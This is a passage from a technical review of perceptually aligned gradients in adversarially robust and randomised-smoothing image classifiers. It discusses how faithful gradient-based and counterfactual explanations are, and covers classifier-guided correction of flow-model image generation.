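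If the gradients matched the class-mean targets exactly, in length as well as direction, the scores would instead be −½‖x − r_c‖². The classifier would then choose the nearest class mean, and its gradient would point along the difference between the means. The experiment doesn't show how close the networks came to either extreme. The networks did become robust, and h doesn't affect the visual check because that check raises a probability. But on CIFAR-10, one arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class mean, which suggests that the mean had no special role.

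### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

If adversarial training were the only way to get recognisable gradients, they might be a side effect of the procedure instead of a consequence of robustness. To check this, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked at randomised smoothing. This method replaces a network f by its average over noisy copies of the input,

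f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], n ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same within an ℓ2 ball around x, and one can estimate the ball's radius by sampling.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. They changed images by up to 40 in ℓ2 distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to raise the score of a chosen class. The changed images took on features of that class for the smoothed network, as they did for an adversarially trained one, but for a standard network they looked like noisy versions of the originals. When the noise had standard deviation σ = 1, the changes tended to form a single object, while at σ = 0.25 they were scattered over the picture. Images generated from random starting points resembled their class but often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping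 dishes.

The evidence is visual, and two details of the method could influence it. Kaur and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 noisy copies, which by itself suppresses any part of the gradient that varies from copy to copy. They also raised the class score instead of the probability because this made the pictures more compelling. One can add an arbitrary h to the class score, so part of the improvement may come from a component that doesn't affect the network's answers.

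Training a linear classifier on noisy inputs changes the direction of its weights, because it adds a ridge term. Smoothing leaves the classifier's score unchanged, because the noise averages to zero. In a network, smoothing can also change the gradient, because the gradient varies between nearby inputs.

Kaur and colleagues concluded that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers but said the cause was unclear. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a partial explanation. It differentiates the cross-entropy loss on noisy inputs with respect to the noise variance, which gives an objective for aligning gradients, and connects this result to Kaur and colleagues' observation. The off-manifold account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* is another possible explanation.

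The findings are compatible if alignment and robustness share a cause. In the linear model, the ridge term causes both, and neither causes the other. Kaur and colleagues' result fits this account because training on noisy inputs adds a ridge term. The success of the diffusion targets fits it too. The argument with h shows why the connection can fail when the gradient contains a part that predictions don't depend on.

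### A clearer gradient belongs to a different classifier

People often use input gradients to explain a classifier's decisions. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier responds to, whether or not it makes sense to a person. By this standard, a linear classifier's gradient w is faithful whatever its angle to the line between the class means, because w and the intercept fully determine the classifier. With the standard weights (2, 20), the classifier is ten times as sensitive to a unit change in the second feature as in the first, even though μ = (2, 0.2) is ten times as large in the first.

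Adversarial training with ε = 0.257 changes the weights to a multiple of (1, 1). The new gradient is closer to μ, and it is as faithful to the robust classifier as the original gradient is to the standard one. The standard and robust classifiers have error rates of 0.23% and 1.4% on unperturbed inputs, so they agree on at least 98% of them. Using the robust classifier's gradient as a more readable explanation of the standard classifier would still misrepresent the standard classifier's sensitivity and some of its decisions. For the input (2, −0.3), the standard score is −2 and the robust score is 1.7, so the classifiers choose opposite classes. The standard classifier is probably right, since under the Gaussian model class −1 is about 55 times as likely as class 1 for this input.

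Ilyas and colleagues reached the same conclusion for networks. They interpret robust training as a prior about which features a model should use, so the clearer gradient reflects a different set of learned features. If a standard network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, an explanation that shows only recognisable ones must leave out part of what the network does. They therefore argue that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the model is trained differently.

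Robust gradients can still be useful for interpretation. Someone who can choose which model to deploy may accept a less accurate one because its faithful explanation is also readable. But that explanation isn't evidence about a standard network trained on the same data.

### Is the difference of means the meaningful direction?

Calling a gradient near μ "better" assumes that an explanation should show the difference between the class means. That difference is worth looking at because it is the change that turns the average member of one class into the average member of the other, and it can be estimated without the covariance. Looking at it also avoids a common misreading of standard weights, in which a reader thinks the classes differ in a feature because its weight is large, when the weight only cancels noise.

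Yet the difference of means doesn't account for how reliable each feature is. The two features of the running example are equally good evidence, but the second makes up only 1% of the squared length of μ. That share depends on the features' units. A spurious feature with a large mean difference would dominate μ. If a class consists of several clusters, or its objects appear in different places, the class mean may not resemble any actual member.

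Ganz and colleagues' pictures show this last problem. Their targets based on representatives have a ghosting effect because each is one image subtracted from another. The diffusion targets concentrate on the object, such as a horse, and show its features. The diffusion targets also gave more robustness than class means in every comparison above. This is consistent with the linear result that the best direction at a moderate budget lies between Σ⁻¹μ and μ, but the diffusion targets also differ from class means in other ways, such as by adapting to each image.

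Subtracting the class averages gives the difference of means without an adversary or a classifier. For Gaussian data, multiplying the standard weights by the covariance Σ also recovers it, since ΣΣ⁻¹μ = μ. The only new information in a gradient near μ is that the classifier responds more to this difference than to others.

### Counterfactual images and image generation

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for a classifier to decide differently. For images, the smallest such change is usually an adversarial example, which is faithful but tells a person little. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network to find changes that people can recognise and that still explain a standard classifier.

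Their method measures the length of a small change δ to an image by how much it changes the internal features of an adversarially trained network:

δᵀGδ, with G = Σ_k w_k J_kᵀJ_k,

where J_k holds the derivatives of the features in layer k and w_k weights that layer. An image generator restricts the search to realistic pictures. The method starts with a path from the original image to a real image of the other class, makes the path as short as possible by this measure, and then pulls its end towards the original while the standard classifier still assigns it to the new class.

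On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, 95% of the resulting images changed the classifier's answer. Zaher and colleagues compared the realism of different methods' images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the feature distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, so lower is better. Their method scored 8.3, and the best of four earlier methods scored 12.7. When a robust network computed the features, the scores were 9.1 and 28.3. Using a robust network this way favours a method built on robust features, although Zaher and colleagues used a separate one for evaluation. They collected no human ratings.

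The same paper also reports a more direct test of gradients, using an earlier method that simply follows the classifier's gradient inside the generator. The method's FID was 25.4 with a standard classifier and 13.2 with a robust one. This supports the view that robust gradients lead to more realistic changes, but the improved images explain the robust classifier, not the standard one.

The main results don't show how much the robust measure of length contributes, because the earlier methods start from the original image and the new one starts from a real image of the other class. The linear model also casts doubt on Zaher and colleagues' claim that their measure penalises changes along brittle directions. For a linear classifier with weights w, the shortest change that flips the answer points along G⁻¹w, where G is the matrix that defines length. A robust network responds weakly to changes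 along brittle directions, so G is small there and the measure treats those changes as short. The generator and the starting image may therefore be largely responsible for avoiding adversarial examples. Even a successful search finds only one change that the standard classifier responds to, and brittle features that the search avoided may affect its decisions more.

A classifier gradient used to generate images only has to be useful for that task, not explain the classifier. Bojan and colleagues improve flow models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. They run the model backwards from real images and train a classifier to distinguish the intermediate images on these reversed paths from those in normal generation. During generation, the gradient of the classifier's log-probability pushes each image towards the paths that end in real images.

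On CIFAR-10, five such corrections lowered the FID of one flow model from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training of the classifier, the gradients were unstable and further corrections helped inconsistently. The training also included a term that aligned the gradient with the direction that removes added noise. Without this term, the gradients were small and further corrections didn't help.

Both classes here consist of partly generated images, so the gradient has no recognisable object class to align with. The alignment term uses neither class means nor human judgement. Bojan and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the noise-removing direction directly, without a classifier or adversary. It did slightly better, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction and 3.37 after eleven.
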